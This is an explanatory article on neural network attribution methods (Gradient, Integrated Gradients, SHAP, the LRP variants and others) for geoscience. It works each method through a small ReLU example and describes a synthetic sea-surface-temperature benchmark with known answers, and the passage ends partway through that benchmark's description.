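# Testing neural network attribution methods on synthetic geoscience data with known answers

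## What an attribution is and why it is hard to check

An attribution method divides one prediction of a neural network among the inputs the network used to compute it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. Weather and climate researchers use these networks to make forecasts, model the climate and detect hazards. The predictions are often good, but nobody can tell from the weights why the network made a particular prediction. Attribution methods are meant to help explain this, and are part of a wider field called explainable AI, or XAI.

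A typical problem is to predict the climate of one region from the state of the world's oceans. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) uses this as its running example. The network takes in a global map of sea surface temperature for one month. The map consists of a few hundred numbers, one per grid point, each giving how far the water is above or below its normal temperature for the season. The network's output is a single number, such as how much wetter or drier than normal the region will be. An attribution method then returns one number for every grid point, and researchers plot these numbers as an attribution map, usually with red for positive and blue for negative. A red patch over the eastern tropical Pacific means that the water temperatures there, in that month, pushed the network's prediction up. How well the patch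 also reflects the Pacific's real influence on the region's rainfall depends on how well the network has learned the climate.

### Contribution and slope

The usual formal definition comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). For a network F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a second input x′, called the baseline, an attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to x′. The definition includes a baseline because saying that a cause produced an outcome means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. For temperature departures, it is often a map of zeros, which represents an ocean at its average temperature everywhere. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the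 baseline similarly, as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero.

Many methods aim for a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the change in the prediction between baseline and input:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Other authors call this property "summation to delta" or, in game theory, "efficiency". Sundararajan and colleagues consider it most clearly desirable when people use the output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, rather than just to pick the most likely label. A rainfall forecast is also used as a quantity.

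Sensitivity is the slope of the output with respect to one input, or how much the prediction changes for a small change in that input alone. (Sundararajan and colleagues use "Sensitivity" as the name of an unrelated axiom about attributions.) A sensitivity differs from an attribution in its units. If the output is in millimetres of rain and the input is in degrees, an attribution is in millimetres, while a sensitivity is in millimetres per degree.

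The function y = 3a − 2b is enough to show the difference between the two. If a = 1 and b = −4, then y = 11.

| Input | Value | Slope | Contribution, baseline (0, 0) | Contribution, baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| b | −4 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Sum | | | 11 | 8 |

Input a is more important by slope, but b contributes more to y because it lies further from its baseline. The slope of b is negative, but its contribution is positive because b itself is negative. In the ocean example, this would be a patch of cold water at a place where warming lowers the prediction. The last column shows that changing the baseline changes the contributions but not the slopes. Both contribution columns satisfy completeness, since y is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 3 at (1, 0). However, completeness rules out only some wrong attributions, because crediting all 11 units to a in the first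 case would also satisfy it.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same point with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The slopes rank the second investment higher, which is the right ranking for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars, so it correctly ranks higher when the question is where the capital came from.

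The baseline needs more care in a nonlinear example. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, consider the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0), where its value is 1. The slope there is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but the whole value comes from the cosine term, so they attribute it to X₂. This is correct only if the cosine term is zero at the baseline, as it is when X₂ = π/2. If the baseline is (0, 0), the prediction equals its baseline value and both attributions are zero.

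Once the baseline is fixed, an input's contribution to a linear function is its slope times its distance from the baseline. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five attribution methods they studied give the same attributions on linear models. In a nonlinear network, the slope varies with the input, and the methods handle this differently, so they can produce different maps for the same prediction.

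### What scientists want from the maps

One purpose of attribution is to find out whether a model is right for the right reasons. Mamalakis and colleagues recall the "clever Hans" problem, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A network can likewise score well by relying on an accidental cue that will fail under new conditions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such checks. For example, Hoffman and colleagues examined a network that forecasts the daily motion of Arctic sea ice and found that its attribution maps agreed with known drivers such as the wind.

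Maps can also help researchers repair models or choose between them. In a study of daily streamflow, Tao and colleagues compared two versions of a network and saw that the modified one gave more weight to precipitation, as a hydrologist would hope. The most ambitious use is to learn new science. Hunt and Turner trained an ensemble of decision trees (not a neural network) on the low-pressure systems that bring much of South Asia's monsoon rain, and used its attributions to study how these systems intensify.

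All of this depends on the map accurately describing the model. Sensitivity maps almost certainly do, because a computer can calculate a network's slopes exactly, using the same procedure as in training. The slopes may still be physically wrong, but that error would be in the network. Weather centres can sometimes test for it, since many traditional forecast models have an adjoint, a companion program that calculates the corresponding slopes from physical equations. Attributions have no comparable check. Higgs and colleagues report that, as of 2026, an objective reference for them is rarely available in realistic applications, and the literature relies largely on expert judgement.

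### Judging a map by eye

Expert judgement usually means applying a method to a problem the scientist already understands, such as telling El Niño years (when the eastern tropical Pacific is unusually warm) from La Niña years (when it is unusually cold), and asking whether the map looks sensible. But a sensible map can still be wrong. As Mamalakis and colleagues point out, if a method highlights a cat's ears in a photograph that a network has labelled "cat", that doesn't prove the network relied on the ears. A network may also have learned to use an absurd cue, in which case a faithful map will look absurd and the scientist will blame the method for the model's fault. Ancona and colleagues expect people to favour maps that match their preconceptions over maps that more closely reflect what the network does. This is especially a problem for scientists hoping to discover new physics, because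 experts will tend to reject the surprising maps that might reveal it.

Experimental evidence suggests that visual inspection is a poor way to judge attribution maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained to classify photographs and progressively replaced its learned weights with random ones, from the output end down, redrawing the maps at each stage. Random weights contain nothing learned, so the maps should lose their structure. With two common methods that multiply slopes by the input, the outline of a photographed bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, even though the rank correlation between the new and original signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Another method, Guided Backpropagation, gave practically the same picture throughout.

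In a second experiment, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet their attribution maps for handwritten digits still traced the digits. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures much like those from some of the attribution methods.

When a method multiplies by the input, the shape of the input appears in the attribution map whatever the slopes are. The same should hold for ocean maps. In a month with a strong El Niño, a large patch may appear over the eastern Pacific simply because the input is large there, and a climate scientist will find that patch convincing.

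*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of these randomisation experiments depends on the data, because Guided Backpropagation passed on specially composed images. Even a pass shows only that the map responds to what the network has learned, not that the map is correct.

### Deleting what the map highlights

Researchers can use a deletion test to check an attribution map by measurement instead of by eye. They rank the inputs by attribution, remove the highest-ranked ones (for instance by setting them to zero), run the network again and record how far its skill or output falls. The fall should be steep if the removed inputs are the ones that matter to the network. An insertion test does the reverse, adding the highlighted inputs to an empty image.

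This is useful for comparing methods, but it cannot show that the best-scoring method is right, because a ranking nobody has tried might produce a much steeper fall. As Mamalakis and colleagues in effect observe, one map will come first even if all of them are poor.

Even the ranking of attribution methods can change during a single test. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time from an image of a handwritten zero, in the order each of two methods ranked them. At first the output changed faster with the ranking from Occlusion-1, which measures the effect of deleting each pixel singly. After about 20 pixels, the ranking from Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes between a baseline and the input, had the larger effect. They concluded that Occlusion-1 better describes pixels in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better describes pixels acting together.

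Deleting parts of an input also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is unusual rather than because it has lost something important. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an empirical test that would separate the effects of artificial inputs, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method.

This problem is worse in geoscience because neighbouring patches of ocean warm and cool together. Resetting a single grid point in the middle of a warm region to its average creates a state that the real ocean does not produce. Higgs and colleagues suggest altering physically coherent groups of variables together instead. That would make the test fairer, but the true contributions would remain unknown.

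### Starting from a known formula

Mamalakis and colleagues proposed testing attribution methods on synthetic problems whose answers are known in advance. They generate many artificial input maps with realistic spatial patterns and choose a formula F, the known function, that turns each map into an output. They then train a network on these input-output pairs without giving it the formula. Finally, they apply the attribution methods to the trained network and compare each resulting attribution map with the true attribution, which they derive from F for a stated baseline.

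The formula has to be nonlinear, like most problems in the field, but simple enough that the true contributions are beyond dispute. A sum of separate terms, one per input, meets both conditions. If y = a² − 2b, with a = 3, b = 1 and a baseline of zero, then a contributes 9 and b contributes −2.

Attribution methods explain the trained network, but the true attribution is derived from the formula. A discrepancy between the two could mean that the method is bad, or that the network learned something other than the formula. Researchers therefore train on unrealistically large datasets, so that the network follows the formula almost perfectly. Small differences remain, so even a perfect method should not be expected to match the true attribution exactly. High accuracy also does not guarantee that the network has learned the formula. Higgs and colleagues note that, where errors grow slowly, a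 network can forecast well even with many incorrect patterns of sensitivity.

The usual score for the comparison is the pattern correlation. With Aᵢ for the attribution at grid point i, Tᵢ for the true attribution there, and Ā and T̄ for their averages over the map, it is

r = Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)(Tᵢ − T̄) / √[Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)² · Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²]

The correlation between two maps is 1 when they have the same pattern, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

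Pattern correlation is unaffected by multiplying a map by a positive number or adding a constant to it. Suppose the true attributions at three points are 3, −1 and 0, which add up to 2. A map with 30, −10 and 0 scores a perfect 1, though every nonzero value is ten times too large. A map with 4, 0 and 1 also scores 1, though it has lost the negative contribution. Published pictures usually hide errors of scale, because researchers commonly divide each map by its largest absolute value before drawing it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that such rescaling hides whether the attributions add up as they should. Completeness tests only the total, so a map with 0, 2 and 0 satisfies it, even though its pattern correlation with the truth is about −0.7.

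## How each attribution method computes its map

Each method takes a trained network and one input, such as a month of sea surface temperatures, and returns one number per grid point. Gradient and SmoothGrad return sensitivities, while Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion-1, SHAP, Deep Taylor, PatternAttribution and the LRP family return attributions. Some of these need only the network's output and gradients, and others work through its internal layers.

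A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by weights, adds them up and adds a constant called the bias. This total is the neuron's preactivation. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to it, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. A forward pass computes all the activations from the input to the output. A backward pass runs from the output to the input and is used to calculate slopes.

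All the methods explain a single output number, but a forecasting network may predict a whole map. Higgs and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. Researchers can compute a separate attribution map for every output, which takes a lot of computation, or they can combine the outputs into one number, such as the average over a region, and explain that. Combining the outputs takes less computation but can hide structure that the separate maps would show.

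### A two-input example

This function is a small network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

F = h₁ + 2h₂ − 2h₃

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 1), h₃ = ReLU(x₂)

For positive inputs, each extra unit of x₁ raises F by 1 when x₁ is below 1 and by 3 when it is above 1. Each extra unit of x₂ lowers F by 2. In the ocean example, x₁ could be a patch of water where warming brings more rain, especially beyond a threshold, and x₂ could be a patch where warming brings less rain.

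At x = (2, 1) the hidden activations are 2, 1 and 1, so F = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. At the baseline (0, 0), F is 0. F is the sum of a term in x₁ and a term in x₂, so the true attribution is 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂.

### Gradient and SmoothGrad

The Gradient method, also known as saliency, is just the slope of the output with respect to each input:

Rᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

At (2, 1) this gives (3, −2). Some versions take the absolute value. Ancona and colleagues reject this for their comparison because it hides whether an input raises or lowers the output.

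In deep networks the slopes tend to look like noise, a problem known as gradient shattering. SmoothGrad tries to reduce the noise by averaging the slopes over m copies of the input, each with different random noise eⱼ added:

Rᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ ∂F/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x + eⱼ

Mamalakis and colleagues draw the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With that much noise, the example's average tends towards (2.7, −1.7), because some of the noisy copies land below x₁ = 1 or below zero, where the slopes are smaller. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the result would be almost the same as Gradient's. SmoothGrad therefore describes the slopes in a neighbourhood whose size the user chooses, but its result is still a sensitivity.

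### Input×Gradient

The simplest way to turn a slope into an attribution is to multiply it by the input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

With a zero baseline, this method is exact for linear functions. For other functions, Higgs and colleagues explain it as a first-order approximation, which estimates the difference between the predictions at x and at an all-zero input by assuming that the slopes at x hold all the way to zero.

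In the example, Input×Gradient gives (6, −2), which adds up to 4, although the prediction is 2. The sum is too high because the method applies the slope of 3 to the whole distance from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 2, but that slope holds only above x₁ = 1.

Input×Gradient can also understate an input's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so Input×Gradient assigns x an attribution of zero, even though x is responsible for the whole output.

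Near any given input, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant that comes entirely from the biases of the active neurons. Input×Gradient accounts only for the linear part, so its total error is the size of this constant. In the example, h₂ has a bias of −1 and a weight of 2, so the constant is −2, which equals the prediction of 2 minus the attribution sum of 4.

### Integrated Gradients

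Integrated Gradients avoids relying on the slope at a single point. The user chooses a baseline x′, and the method averages the slope along the straight line from x′ to x:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)

As α goes from 0 to 1 in the example, x₁ moves from 0 to 2. The slope for x₁ is 1 over the first half of the path and 3 over the second half, so the average is 2 and the attribution is 2 × 2 = 4. The slope for x₂ is −2 throughout, so its attribution is −2. The result, (4, −2), is the true attribution.

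A computer approximates the integral with an average over m points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They recommend checking completeness and adding points if the total is off. With three evenly spaced points ending at x, the example gives 4.67 for x₁. The attributions then add up to 2.67 instead of 2, which shows that more points are needed. With one point and a zero baseline, the method is the same as Input×Gradient.

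Any path from the baseline to the input would give attributions that satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues justify choosing the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the function, and the two have equal values in both x and x′, they should receive equal credit. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this.

### Occlusion-1 and SHAP

Occlusion-1 uses no slopes. It sets one input to zero, runs the network again and records the change in the output:

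Rᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ = 0)

In the example, F(2, 1) − F(0, 1) = 2 − (−2) = 4, and F(2, 1) − F(2, 0) = 2 − 4 = −2. These differences again match the true attribution. In general, Occlusion-1 attributions may not add up to the prediction, because the method tests each input only while all the others are present.

SHAP removes inputs in every possible combination. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Let N be the set of all n inputs, and let F(S) be the network's output when the inputs in the subset S have their actual values and the others have baseline values. Then

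φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when input i joins the subset. The first is a weight, and it has a simple meaning. If the inputs switch from baseline to actual values one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S switch before i does. A Shapley value is therefore an input's average effect over all n! orders.

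The example's two inputs can be switched in only two orders. If x₁ switches first, the output goes from F(0, 0) = 0 to F(2, 0) = 4 and then down to F(2, 1) = 2. If x₂ switches first, the output goes from 0 to −2 and then up to 2. Either way x₁ adds 4 and x₂ subtracts 2, so the Shapley values are 4 and −2.

SHAP can use one state as the baseline or average over a sample of states. Shapley values satisfy completeness and consistency, which means that if a network changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same in every subset, the input's attribution does not fall. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, showed that within a broad class of methods, only Shapley values have both properties and also give zero attribution to any input marked as missing.

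### Passing the prediction backwards with LRP-z

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of methods that divide the prediction layer by layer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes the procedure as a forward-backward loop. The forward pass records the activations. The backward pass starts with the prediction, splits it among the neurons of the last hidden layer, splits each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer below, and continues to the input. A neuron's share is called its relevance. For a classifier, Mamalakis and colleagues start from the score of the chosen class before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

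The members of the family differ in the rule for splitting. The LRP-z rule splits a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each neuron below contributed to its preactivation:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼxᵢ and zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the lower layer (or the input in the bottom layer), wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting neuron i to neuron j in the layer above, and bⱼ is the bias of neuron j.

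In the example, the output neuron has a relevance of 2. Its preactivation is also 2, made up of 2 from h₁, 2 from h₂ and −2 from h₃, so these are the relevances of the three hidden neurons. The next step passes the 2 from h₁ to x₁ and the −2 from h₃ to x₂. Neuron h₂ has a bias of −1, and x₁ contributed 2 to its preactivation of 2 − 1 = 1, so x₁ receives 2/1 times the relevance of h₂, which is 4. The final map is (6, −2), the same as for Input×Gradient. It sums to 4 rather than 2 because the remaining −2 went to the bias, which the map doesn't include.

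LRP-z becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives 5 from one neuron and −4.99 from another, their shares of the relevance are 500 and −499. The LRP-ε rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the magnitude of the denominator. Some relevance then disappears at every layer, and more disappears when ε is larger.

### Why LRP-α1β0 mixes signs

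Another way to avoid cancellation is to treat positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The superscript + means that only positive contributions count, and the superscript − that only negative ones do. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the setting α = 2, β = 1 worked well on an image network called CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. The second setting is LRP-α1β0, and it removes the negative term altogether:

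Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) Rⱼ

In the example, h₁ and h₂ each contribute 2 to the output and h₃ contributes −2. The rule drops h₃ and divides the prediction of 2 equally between h₁ and h₂. Each passes its share of 1 to x₁, so the map is (2, 0). The map adds up to the prediction, but it omits the negative contribution of x₂ and shows only half the positive contribution of x₁.

This might suggest that LRP-α1β0 simply shows the helpful inputs and leaves out the harmful ones. A change in the wiring shows otherwise. Replace h₃ with two neurons, h₃ₐ and h₃ᵦ, both equal to ReLU(x₂), and replace the term −2h₃ with

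+1·h₃ₐ − 3·h₃ᵦ

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, but the output neuron now receives three positive contributions: 2 from h₁, 2 from h₂ and 1 from h₃ₐ. LRP-α1β0 divides the prediction among them in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, so they get 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and the map becomes (1.6, 0.4). Input x₂ still lowers the prediction by 2, but its share is now positive. With weights of +10 and −12 instead of +1 and −3, the map would be about (0.57, 1.43), and x₂ would look like the main reason for the prediction.

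LRP-α1β0 highlights an input if it has some positive route to the output, however strong its negative routes are. In a network with hundreds of neurons per layer, most inputs probably have both kinds of route. Mamalakis and colleagues observed that when they applied LRP-α1β0 to a linear model, it highlighted only the inputs with positive contributions. This fits the rule, because a linear model has a single route from each input to the output, so no input can have both a positive and a negative route.

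The map's colours don't show which inputs raise the prediction and which lower it. The ratio zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ is never negative, so every share has the same sign as the relevance above it, and therefore the same sign as the prediction. When the prediction is negative, the whole map is zero or negative. For example, at x = (2, 4) the original network gives F = 2 + 2 − 8 = −4, and the true attribution is (4, −8). LRP-α1β0 splits −4 between h₁ and h₂, the only neurons with positive contributions, and returns (−4, 0). It attributes the entire negative prediction to the first input, even though that input raises the prediction and only the second lowers it.

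Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network with more neurons than it needs can represent the same function with different sets of weights, and that the set it ends up with after training may depend on its random starting weights. Two researchers could therefore train networks that compute the same function and get different LRP-α1β0 maps for the same prediction.

### LRP-composite and the flat rule

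*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that no single LRP rule suits every model and dataset. A composite therefore uses different rules in different layers, depending on whether they are fully connected or convolutional. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, while in a convolutional layer, each neuron sees only a small patch and the same weights apply at every position on the map. Networks for images usually have convolutional layers at the bottom and fully connected layers at the top.

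LRP-composite, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended in 2020, applies LRP-z in the fully connected layers and LRP-α1β0 in the convolutional layers. LRP-z gives the neurons at the top of the convolutional part both positive and negative relevance. LRP-α1β0 then passes these signs back toward the input, and because it ignores cancelling contributions, the map is smoother than with LRP-z alone. Outside geoscience, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a similar combination for microscope images of tissue, with LRP-ε in the fully connected layer and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers.

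The composite can be applied to the example by treating the connections from the inputs to the hidden neurons as the convolutional part. LRP-z gives the hidden neurons 2, 2 and −2. LRP-α1β0 then passes these values to the inputs unchanged, because each hidden neuron has only one input and the rule leaves out the negative bias. The result is (4, −2), which is the true attribution, and splitting h₃ in two does not change it.

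The example favours the composite because no neuron in the example's lower layer combines helpful and harmful inputs. If the convolutional part instead computes F = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the composite gives (1, 0) at the input (2, 1) and misses the effect of x₂. The composite therefore still has the sign problem, but only in the lower layers.

A variant adds a flat rule in the lowest layer or layers. It divides each neuron's relevance equally among all the neurons or inputs connected to it, whatever their values and weights:

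Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ / nⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of neurons or inputs that feed neuron j

In a convolutional layer, the flat rule spreads relevance evenly over a small patch, which makes the map coarser. Applying it to more layers makes the map coarser still. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) uses it in the bottom layers of networks that play Atari games. Mamalakis and colleagues warn against using it in fully connected layers. In the example, if all three hidden neurons connect to both inputs, even with some weights equal to zero, the rule gives each input half of the total of 2, so the map is (1, 1). Similarly, in a fully connected first layer, it would give every point in the ocean the same relevance.

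### Deep Taylor and PatternAttribution

Deep Taylor decomposition also passes relevance backwards, but it derives its shares from a local linear approximation of each neuron. For every neuron j it looks for a root point x̂, a set of values close to the actual ones at which the relevance of that neuron would be zero. The lower neurons then receive

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) · ∂Rⱼ/∂xᵢ, with the slope evaluated at the root point for neuron j

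In a ReLU network, the activations entering a hidden layer are never negative, so one can reach a root point by shrinking only those with positive weights, all by the same fraction. Only these activations change, so only they receive relevance, in proportion to zᵢⱼ⁺, which is the LRP-α1β0 rule. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore treat Deep Taylor and LRP-α1β0 as equivalent for ReLU networks, and Deep Taylor has the same problem with signs. LRP-α1β0 still returns a map for negative predictions, but Deep Taylor is undefined for them, a serious limitation for climate departures, which are negative about half the time.

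PatternAttribution starts from the idea that an input contains both a signal, which is relevant to the prediction, and a distractor, which is not. Suppose a network has to recover a signal s from two measurements, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is unrelated noise. The right formula is x₁ − x₂. Input×Gradient then assigns s + d to x₁ and −d to x₂, although x₂ contains no signal and serves only to cancel the noise. PatternAttribution gives s to x₁ and nothing to x₂. It does this with the rule

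Rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaᵢⱼRⱼ

where the sum covers only the neurons that are active for this prediction. The number aᵢⱼ measures how strongly the activation of neuron i varies together with the preactivation of neuron j across the training data. A PatternAttribution map therefore depends on the statistics of the training data as well as on the function the network computes, and the two-input example has no value for it until someone specifies a dataset.

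### Deep SHAP

Exact Shapley values are out of reach for a map with hundreds of grid points. Deep SHAP approximates them by calculating Shapley values for small components of the network and passing the results back through the layers. It builds on a method called DeepLIFT, which resembles LRP-z but works with differences from the baseline. It starts from F(x) − F(x′) and divides it by the rule

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (zᵢⱼ − z′ᵢⱼ) / (zⱼ − z′ⱼ) ] Rⱼ

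where the primes mark values from a forward pass on the baseline. The bias appears in both zⱼ and z′ⱼ, so it cancels. In the example, the preactivation of h₂ rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input. All of this increase of 2 comes from x₁, so x₁ receives exactly the relevance of 2 that h₂ holds, instead of the 4 it received under LRP-z. Together with the 2 from h₁ this makes 4, and the map is (4, −2). With a sample of baselines, Deep SHAP averages over them.

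Like LRP-α1β0, this approximation can depend on the wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks to show it:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two functions are identical, and both equal 1 at (3, 1). With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values both give (1.5, −0.5) for either network. The DeepLIFT rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g. It therefore lacks implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines as requiring an attribution to depend only on the function a model computes, not on how the model is built.

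Sundararajan and colleagues make the same criticism of LRP in general, but that is too broad. LRP-z with the bias in the denominator, as above, gives (3, −1) for both f and g. This answer is poor because it sums to 2 instead of 1, but it does not depend on how the network is wired.

### When different methods give the same map

LRP-z is independent of the wiring here because in ReLU networks it is the same method as Input×Gradient. Ancona and colleagues proved this by rewriting LRP-ε, with a negligibly small ε, as the input times a modified slope. An ordinary backward pass multiplies by the slope of the nonlinear function at each neuron, while LRP multiplies by the ratio of the neuron's output to its preactivation. For ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the preactivation is positive and 0 when it is negative.

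For other nonlinear functions, the ratio of output to preactivation can differ greatly from the slope. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, has a value of about 0.5 and a slope of about 0.25 near zero. At a preactivation of 0.01, the ratio is therefore about 50, or 200 times the slope. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid neurons because a few inputs received nearly all the relevance.

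In a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same map as Input×Gradient. Shrinking the whole input towards zero shrinks every preactivation by the same factor, so no neuron switches on or off. The gradient is therefore constant along the path, and averaging it changes nothing. Trained networks normally have biases, and the difference between the two maps shows how much the gradient changes between the baseline and the input.

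Integrated Gradients, exact SHAP and Occlusion-1 give the same attributions for additively separable functions, which are sums of terms that each depend on one input, F = C₁(x₁) + … + Cₙ(xₙ). Switching input i from its baseline value x′ᵢ to its actual value xᵢ changes F by Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(x′ᵢ), regardless of the other inputs. Occlusion-1 measures this change once, and SHAP averages it over all orders in which the inputs can be switched. Integrated Gradients integrates the slope of Cᵢ between the same two values, which gives the same difference. All three must use the same baseline, which is zero for Occlusion-1. When inputs interact, as in a product, the three methods can disagree.

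The difference Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(x′ᵢ) is also the true attribution, so these three methods would score perfectly on any additively separable benchmark if the network had learned the formula exactly and the numerical approximation used enough steps. Any shortfall comes from the network or the approximation. Input×Gradient and the LRP rules have no such guarantee, so their scores reflect both the network's errors and the methods' own errors.

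### What each method costs

The table gives the results for the two-input example at (2, 1) and the computation needed for one map with n inputs. The composite assumes a convolutional first layer, and SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Type | x₁ | x₂ | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True attribution | | 4 | −2 | |
| Gradient | Sensitivity | 3 | −2 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
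| SmoothGrad | Sensitivity | 2.7 | −1.7 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per noisy copy |
| Input×Gradient | Attribution | 6 | −2 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| LRP-z | Attribution | 6 | −2 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor | Attribution | 2 | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| LRP-composite | Attribution | 4 | −2 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Attribution | 4 | −2 | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
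| Occlusion-1 | Attribution | 4 | −2 | n + 1 forward passes |
| Exact SHAP | Attribution | 4 | −2 | 2ⁿ forward passes |
| Deep SHAP | Attribution | 4 | −2 | Grows with the number of baseline states |

The number of inputs makes the biggest difference to computing time. A backward pass computes the values for all inputs at once, so the number of passes Integrated Gradients needs depends on the number of steps, not the size of the map. Occlusion-1 needs a new forward pass for every grid point, which is manageable for a few hundred points but much slower for large images. Ancona and colleagues cite a more elaborate method of the same kind that can take hours for one image.

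Exact SHAP is practical only for a handful of inputs. It needs about a thousand forward passes for 10 inputs, about a million for 20, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Researchers can sample the orders instead of using them all, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that each order still takes n forward passes, or 10,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Grouping neighbouring grid points into superpixels reduces n but makes the map coarser.

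Deep SHAP avoids this growth, although Mamalakis and colleagues still list the amount of computation it needs as a drawback. PatternAttribution must first do extra computation to estimate the signal directions from the training data, but after that each map takes only one forward and one backward pass.

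## The synthetic sea-surface-temperature benchmark

In their 2022 benchmark, Mamalakis and colleagues applied their known-formula approach to a synthetic seasonal forecast, in which a network predicts one region's climate from sea-surface temperatures around the world. They used the benchmark to score eight attribution methods.

### One million artificial months

Each input is a monthly map of sea surface temperature departures on a 10° by 10° grid, with 18 rows and 36 columns. Of the 648 cells, 458 contain ocean temperatures and serve as inputs to the network.

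The researchers drew the maps from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve for many variables at once. They set the average at every grid point to zero and took the covariances, which measure how strongly each pair of points varies together, from the correlations between grid points in observed monthly temperatures. The artificial maps therefore contain warm and cold patches of realistic size, and distant regions tend to warm together in them if they do so in reality.

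Because these are correlations, every grid point has a variance of 1, and one unit of temperature means one local standard deviation. This helps with training because networks usually need inputs on a common scale, but it removes a real difference between the eastern tropical Pacific, where temperatures vary widely, and parts of the ocean where they vary less. The normal distribution also makes every pattern as likely as its opposite. Each map is independent of the one before it, so patterns do not persist from month to month.

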